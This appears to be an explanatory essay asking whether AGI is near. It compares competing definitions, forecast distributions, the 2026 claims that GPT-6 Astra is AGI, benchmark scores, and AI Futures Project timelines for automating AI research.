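# Is AGI close? The case for near timelines and the capabilities still missing

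## What AGI means and what a timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, as opposed to a program that does one thing well, such as play chess. The term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some of them felt that projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

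Some leaders of AI companies now say that AGI has arrived or will arrive within a few years. Other researchers answer that today's systems still lack abilities a general system needs. They say these systems cannot reliably regulate themselves or recognise when they are uninformed or wrong, do not learn while in use, and do not produce their own training data. The dispute is partly about what the systems can do, but a good part of it is about what "AGI" means and how people read forecast dates.

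### Three families of definition

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes systems that need a person to check each step, as well as those that only match a competent worker. Read literally, it also includes work such as plumbing and nursing, but few people now read it that way. Mitchell told Scientific American that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Anyone who cites the charter should therefore say whether they mean all work or only work done at a computer.

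OpenAI has not replaced that wording. *Our principles*, by its chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining the term again. A few months later the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler, 2026). No test could confirm or refute a claim about AGI in that sense.

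Other researchers define AGI by comparison with a human mind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score it on ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and the storage of new long-term memories. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The standard is one educated person rather than the combined expertise of all educated people, and it excludes physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could meet their standard and still lack the specialized knowledge that most jobs require.

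François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns rather than by how skilled it is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives his short definition as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The longer version measures how efficiently a system gains new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its practice and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two chess players reach the same rating, one after a thousand games and the other after a hundred million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the first is much more intelligent. He argues that a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill, which hides how well it copes with tasks nobody prepared it for.

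ARC Prize presents this as an objection to the work-based definition as a measure of intelligence, and it is a good one. The objection is weaker when the definition is used to measure consequences. An employer who wants contracts reviewed has no reason to care how the reviewer learned the skill, and a system that learned inefficiently can still put people out of work.

Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on which family of definition is used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several families to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It was not supported under those based on tests of human mental abilities or on skill acquisition, and the result under the economic definition was unclear without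 evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these verdicts may well be out of date, and one person did all the scoring. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

George Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Those definitions concerned breadth, but lately the term has also come to imply superhuman ability. Breadth and ability are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but rather bad.

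The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the word is still useful despite this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, but on the way up they can't name the step at which they entered, and the concept becomes less useful as they get closer. For his own forecasts, Ord prefers a threshold based on effects, "transformative AI", which is roughly a system that could double the pace of technological progress or take over from humanity if its aims went wrong. Many forecasters use similar milestones, which may not match any of the definitions above.

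### How developers make and run today's systems

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, or software built around one. These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages in which developers determine the weights.

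Developers first gather and clean a very large collection of text, often with images and audio. During the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and when the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. This process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns facts and grammar because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them in by hand.

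Developers then train the base model further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score reflects human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the score, for example by checking whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Developers have used this kind of training to get models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to this later training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

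A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, even if ten thousand users correct the same mistake. The developer may later train an updated version on that feedback, but that learning happens at the company rather than during the conversations.

A released model can draw on its weights and its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the context window of the company's leading models at up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the software has the model summarise everything so far and replaces the original with the summary, which risks losing details. For memory across conversations, the model writes notes to a file. If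 a user states a preference on Tuesday and starts a new conversation on Thursday, the software adds the note before the user's first message. The model then behaves as though it remembered, although its weights haven't changed.

The scaffold, the software that handles files, tools and repeated turns, can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second run also cost less. A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. The results also raise the question of whether good notes and a large context window amount to learning or only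 substitute for it, which matters a great deal under Chollet's definition.

### A timeline is a spread of probability

A timeline forecast is properly a spread of probability over many years. People usually give it as a single year, which can misrepresent it badly. For example, a hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2027 might assign the following chances to the arrival of an AI that can do any job a person does at a computer.

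| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 14% | 38% |
| 2030 | 10% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |
| 2032 | 5% | 60% |
| 2033 | 4% | 64% |
| 2034–2035 | 3% a year | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 2% a year | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2028. Yet the forecaster gives only a 24% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, falls in the spring of 2031. The two come apart because the distribution leans: the milestone cannot arrive before the present, whereas it can be delayed almost without limit. The 10th percentile falls early in 2028 and the 90th at the end of 2045. Between them lies the 80% interval, and even this span of nearly eighteen years leaves a one-in-five chance of arrival outside it. (An average date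 is no help here, since "never" has no date to average.)

Real forecasts have this shape. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines. His forecast peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of AGI arriving by then and a median of 2030.

Confusing the two figures can make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. If a newspaper reported the invented forecaster's 2028 one year and 2031 the next, its readers would think the forecast had slipped by three years. Something close to this happened to the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the Washington Post compared their old most likely year with a new median. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

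A median can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass and the milestone has not arrived. The forecaster removes the 24% probability given to arrival by then and rescales the remaining 76%. The new median falls around the middle of 2033, more than two years later than before, although the only new information is that two years passed without the milestone. A forecaster whose dates keep moving later may have been wrong all along, but a lopsided forecast implies a modest drift of this kind from the start.

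That revised median is a conditional forecast, one that holds on the supposition that something else is true. Many published timelines are conditional, and the condition easily drops out when people repeat them. Say the invented forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that spending on AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. If it does, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 70%; if it does not, 15%. The overall chance is

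0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48,

which agrees with the table. Someone who quotes "70% by 2030" and someone who quotes "48% by 2030" may be describing the same opinion.

A forecasting model's output is also conditional, because it depends on the model being roughly right. The AI Futures Project therefore publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts alongside its model's results. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median for automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI at the level of top human experts was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

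### Two meanings of "credible"

Calling a near timeline credible can mean that it is more likely than not, or only that it is likely enough to plan for. The invented forecaster, who gives the milestone a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, does not expect it by then but could still call that timeline credible in the second sense, since most people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

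In Forethought, Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but the mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as usual for that reason. The probability that justifies preparing depends on the stakes. If preparation costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile on average at any probability above 10%. But if "credible" means likely enough to act on, a large enough loss makes almost any probability credible, and the word no longer indicates how likely the event is. Stating the probability avoids this problem.

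The two senses also explain some of the apparent disagreement. Ord observes that one camp stresses how large the consequences would be if AI transformed the world within a few years. The other replies that ten or twenty years is more likely, and both are right according to Ord's own probability distribution.

To interpret the claim "AGI is likely by 2030", a reader needs to know which milestone it refers to, what probability it assigns, and what evidence supports it. The milestone needs particular care when the speaker's company gains from a generous reading of it. Aguilera Briones recommends that anyone who adopts a definition record who wrote it and who profits from the conclusions it leads to. "Likely" may mean 55% or 95%, and the forecast may or may not depend on a condition. The evidence also has to match the milestone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation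 gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but worse in real-world use. A high benchmark score is therefore fairly direct evidence of skill at similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that a system can take over most paid work.

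## The view that AGI is already here, and the tests that bear on it

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had used Nvidia's chips to train the model.

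Brockman's claim is less definite than the headlines suggest. Information Age quotes him as expecting that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and possibly to Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he called the definition "this blurry thing" and said that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, Astra or the next one. Because that range covers three models, it is hard to see what result on Astra could count against his claim.

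His main reason was computer use. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it could mark the start of the AGI era. A model with this skill reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate almost any program a person can. Earlier models could only use software that a programmer had specially connected to them. Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) cites a second reason from a separate interview, Astra's ability to work on long tasks by itself.

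Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts.

Huang offered less argument for his statement. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. In his September posts, he also mentioned that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would soon come online. His commercial interest in the claim is a reason to ask for evidence. iFeng's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI on a podcast as very poorly defined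 and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, reviewed both statements a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Anyone judging whether they were right therefore has to use someone else's standard.

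### The argument from human limits

The most careful case that AGI has already arrived came seven months before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature, argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who wrote it, work across philosophy, machine learning and linguistics.

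They define AGI informally as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...", and they assume that humans have general intelligence. Even physicists make mistakes in physics, and nobody has mastered every subject, so they argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. They argue that it also doesn't require a mind built like a human one, or abilities beyond the human range. In their view, it requires competence across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth within them.

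They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The lowest tier requires literacy and adequate conversation, which is about what Turing's test would demand. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Leading models had passed the lower two, and hardly any human passes the third. The authors point out that we grant general intelligence to a stranger after a few minutes of talk, which is far weaker evidence than we have about the models.

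They also answer the usual objections, though these replies vary more in strength than the rest of their argument. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, includes several of them. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories too. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly but never spoke first would still be intelligent. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who trained for ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This last reply is the opposite of Chollet's view, and the two sides use the word "intelligence" for different purposes.

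The argument is right that generality cannot require mastering everything, since no human does. But this only justifies overlooking gaps in abilities that vary from person to person. A historian who can't do calculus, for example, is no less intelligent for it. Practically every adult can remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, and the fact that all humans have limits is no reason to overlook the lack of such an ability in an AI system.

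Defenders can reply by comparing the models to people with amnesia. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that such deficits deprive anyone of general intelligence. He seems right about intelligence, but the comparison is less helpful under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs.

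In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to relying on behaviour to judge intelligence. He argues that an enormous look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test but would have no intelligence. He grants that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but regards the point as conceptual. Maudlin says a shopper can usually judge fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, knowing how a machine produces its answers should affect what we conclude from them.

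When a person passes a bar exam, we can predict a lot about what else they can do, because we know how people come to pass bar exams. A machine may have passed by another route, in which case the same score predicts less about how it will do on the next task. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is "really" intelligent.

Daniel Story, another of the Daily Nous commenters, finds an inconsistency in the commentary. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics include what humans do with their bodies. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes a related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters for anyone reading Brockman or Huang. Even if Chen and colleagues are right that a model has the kind of intelligence an ordinary person has, it wouldn't follow that the model outperforms people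 at most paid work, which is what investors and governments mostly care about.

An older version of the argument is more limited and easier to defend. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AI had already achieved generality. They compared the models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians count as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though any modern computer outclasses it. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. On this view, we can infer little about what Astra can do from the arrival of AGI.

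### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, the October 2025 paper that defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, is the most detailed attempt to replace such arguments with a measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten abilities, worth up to ten points each, and divide those into smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. An assessor gives the system tasks like those in psychologists' tests of people and adds up the points. A total of 100% is AGI.

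Assessors judge the tasks by hand and may add the best evaluations available at the time, rather than using a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test but leaves more room for disagreement over scores. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
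| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Following and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in an unfamiliar problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0% | 0% |
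| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quick reactions and simple comparisons | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, all from seven abilities. The scores for the other three, storage, retrieval and speed, did not change. If those three stayed where they were and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 70 + 0 + 4 + 3 = 77%. Extending the overall trend to 100% before the end of the decade therefore assumes that those three will improve too.

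The zero for storage deserves the most attention. Hendrycks and colleagues define this ability as stably acquiring and keeping new information from recent experience. Its tasks include recalling the gist of a story, carrying out a procedure when given only its name, and applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. Once a conversation has ended, a model with fixed weights cannot do these without notes, but it can do some of them with a notes file. The score therefore depends on whether the assessor tests the bare model or the whole product, and by Brockman's reasoning it should be the product.

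A zero in one row barely shows in the total, because the total is a plain average. Write each GPT-5 score as a fraction of its maximum, and the average is

(0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.57.

A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in storage would score 90%, which sounds like near-AGI. An alternative is the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the ten fractions together and takes the tenth root. Any zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 scores 0% on this measure, as does GPT-4. Now suppose that GPT-5 earned a single point out of ten for storage. Its plain average would go from 57% to 58%. Its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 49%:

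(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.49.

That jump also counts against the geometric mean, since a trivial improvement shouldn't raise a score from zero to half. A profoundly deaf adult might score zero on auditory processing and therefore zero overall, despite being obviously intelligent. The plain average treats abilities as interchangeable, so ten points of mathematics make up for ten points of memory, while the geometric mean treats every ability as indispensable. Neither assumption holds for all ten abilities. Captions can replace hearing in most office work, but it is much harder to work around an employee who remembers nothing from one day to the next. The table is therefore more informative than either average.

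The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra and other 2026 models have no official score. Astra would almost certainly do better than GPT-5 on reasoning with unfamiliar problems. It is also far stronger in mathematics, but it could not score higher there because GPT-5 already had full marks, and ability beyond that of an educated adult earns no points.

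### Astra against the older tests

AGI Society took the opposite approach and compared one system with many proposed tests. It starts from the observation that no test for AGI is generally accepted. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain. The coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Nilsson's employment test is the closest to the OpenAI charter because it concerns the jobs a machine could do.

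For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for the imitation game, because a model had passed it a year and a half before Astra. Johnson describes a March 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. Although this is the most famous test in the field, the argument over AGI continued much as before.

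Astra's results are high but uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist questions across many fields. Astra also scored high on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle environments, although ARC Prize warns against reading those scores as proof of AGI. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Of these tests, OSWorld is the closest to the skill Brockman based his case on, and Astra failed more than a quarter of the test. We can't tell from the score alone whether a competent office worker would do better or worse.

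The review also points out that a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable OpenAI model had produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check, so Astra can be credited only with the second step. Similarly, driverless cars, protein-folding programs and other specialised systems do not together make one general system, unless a single one of them can call on the rest.

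The Marcus–Brundage list is the most concrete of the recent proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry who also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, drew it up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage to settle a disagreement about what AI would achieve by the end of 2027. It contains ten varied tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus brought up the list again in his reply to Huang.

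An ordinary educated person can do several of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and answering questions about the characters' motives, or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others are professional, such as writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, or more than 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description. One is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

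The threshold of eight tasks is stricter than it looks, because a system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would finish with seven. To pass, it must match the very best humans on at least one task, which Chen and colleagues placed in their superhuman tier and explicitly did not require. There is good evidence that Astra can do the game and proof tasks. Its high scores on examinations and coding tests are weak evidence that it can do the film task, and nothing yet suggests it can do the Pulitzer task. On present evidence Astra has not reached eight, though a fair-minded judge could expect it or a successor to get close.

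### Levels in place of a threshold

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind suggested that it was a mistake to treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, separated the range of a system's abilities from how well it performs, and graded performance as "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" or "Superhuman". An emerging system performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a competent one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. Scientific American reports that the paper rated ChatGPT and a few other language models of the time as emerging.

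The scheme fits the history well because it is consistent with both Agüera y Arcas's claim that generality came early and his critics' claim that it wasn't worth much. But as Scientific American notes, the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human standard for each. Without those details, one can place Astra above "emerging" with some confidence but can't settle whether it is "competent" or "expert".

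Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026 partly fills the gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system's results on each with those of a sample of adults. The faculties overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they also include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting distraction. These are close to what critics say current systems lack. Comparing a system with a range of people is also better than comparing it with an imagined "well-educated adult", because it shows whether the system falls below nearly everyone or only below the average.

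### Do human tests suit machines?

All these schemes rely to some degree on comparison with humans, and several psychologists and philosophers think this undermines them. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's score on an exam made for people doesn't mean it can do what a person with the same score could do. We can assume that a person who passes a medical exam can also tell a cup from a saucer, but in a machine the two abilities may be unrelated.

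*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that an excellent IQ score does not justify assuming any capacity outside the kind of task tested, and that a bizarre mistake no person would make does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Sceptics who collect silly errors and enthusiasts who collect exam results are both inferring general ability from performance on particular tasks.

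Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, doubts that the tests measure intelligence even in people. He told Scientific American that they capture what a culture values at a given moment. Schoolchildren now pass calculus, which was beyond nearly everyone a few centuries ago, but this doesn't mean they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

The ten-ability definition is more exposed to this criticism than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. Psychologists arrived at the list by studying which test results rise and fall together among humans, which is good evidence about how human abilities group but no evidence about how a language model's do. The definition can be partly defended on the grounds that it tests narrow abilities one at a time because a system can pass a broad task by some compensating trick. And if the purpose is to find out whether a machine can stand in for a person, it makes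 sense to test the things people can do, however the machine does them. But neither point justifies the equal weights, since nothing in the human data shows that reaction time should count for as much as reasoning.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are unavoidable, AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan", because no system can be best at everything.

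Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. That is a weak answer. A better one is that most definitions of AGI don't require the kind of general intelligence Gopnik denies. The charter's definition concerns a range of work, whether the worker does it with one all-purpose faculty or many specialized ones that cooperate. The trade-offs she describes may also constrain machines less, since an engineer can run a fast learner and a steady planner side by side. Her objection does count against measuring intelligence with a single number, and against inferring from success in mathematics that other abilities must follow.

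### One system, several verdicts

Astra's abilities are the same whichever definition one applies, but the answer changes.

| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks | Yes, like the models of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | The breadth and depth of an individual human | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range, graded by performance | General; the grade depends on the tasks chosen |
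| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten human abilities | Not scored; no, if memory storage is still below full marks |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten set tasks | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |

Astra meets definitions of AGI that require only breadth at roughly human level. It fails, or has not been shown to meet, definitions that also require every basic human ability, a few extraordinary ones, or superiority across most jobs. Brockman's and Huang's statements are therefore defensible on at least two published definitions, but not yet on the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires results in real work that benchmark scores cannot establish.

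The consultancy Forrester reaches an intermediate verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which finds that Astra barely meets two of Forrester's own three criteria. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies did, sets a standard that no current model approaches. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human mind and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

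Ben Goertzel, another of those early researchers, has been using Astra in his own work. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Astra therefore fails a definition of AGI based on creativity, though an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably consider its speed enough to pass.

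## The view that AGI will arrive within a few years

Someone can think that Astra falls well short of AGI and still expect AGI by 2028. The usual argument for such an early date is that AI can help the companies that build it. Much of AI research is programming, which AI has become good at. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write more than half of the code at the leading AI companies.

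On this view, AI will take over the programming in AI research and then the rest of the work, including choosing experiments. The automated researchers will then work on whatever AI still can't do. If today's models fall short of AGI because of poor long-term memory, for example, a company running thousands of these researchers day and night may solve that problem quickly. A list of missing abilities therefore does little to persuade people who hold this view, unless it includes one that automated researchers couldn't develop.

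In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has turned this argument into dated forecasts. It divides the route into three milestones.

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. This compares two losses, so a company could reach the milestone and keep every engineer.
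- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

The group's dates for "AGI" refer to the last of these. That standard is much higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, which is a well-educated adult, but it still leaves out physical work.

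Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects AI to move quickly from automating research to expert ability at everything, because a company can use its automated researchers to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with longer timelines usually dispute this step. They think progress will depend on things outside the laboratory, such as data from fields other than AI research. An automated researcher can run an experiment on a small model and see the result the same day. But however clever it is, it may have to wait years to find out whether a hiring decision or a legal strategy was good.

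### The August forecasts

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with a separate forecast from each of them for Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

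All three give coding automation a one-in-ten chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, but they disagree widely about how late it could be. Kokotajlo gives it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gives it the same chance of arriving by 2070.

Lifland's dates are later partly because he allows for mistakes in the group's forecasting model. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he did the same in 2025, when he said 2030 for a similar milestone and the model at the time gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data would slow progress a bit. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%, in part to allow for unknown obstacles.

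Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident, because three methods had given him similar dates. They were based on the speed-up that AI gives programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods themselves. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation before he chose his inputs for it.

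### The simple extrapolation

That speed-up calculation is easy to reproduce. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so 1x means no help. The calculation assumes that the amount of help, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x in August 2026, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months, and guessed that Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings:

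4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from the middle of August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows what happens with other doubling times and thresholds.

| Doubling time | 20x threshold | 32x threshold | 100x threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| 5 months | May 2028 | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| 8 months | June 2029 | December 2029 | January 2031 |

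The 32x threshold is the median in the forecasters' full model, and they derived the 3.5-month doubling time from surveys of Anthropic staff. The 8-month and 100x values are included only to widen the range.

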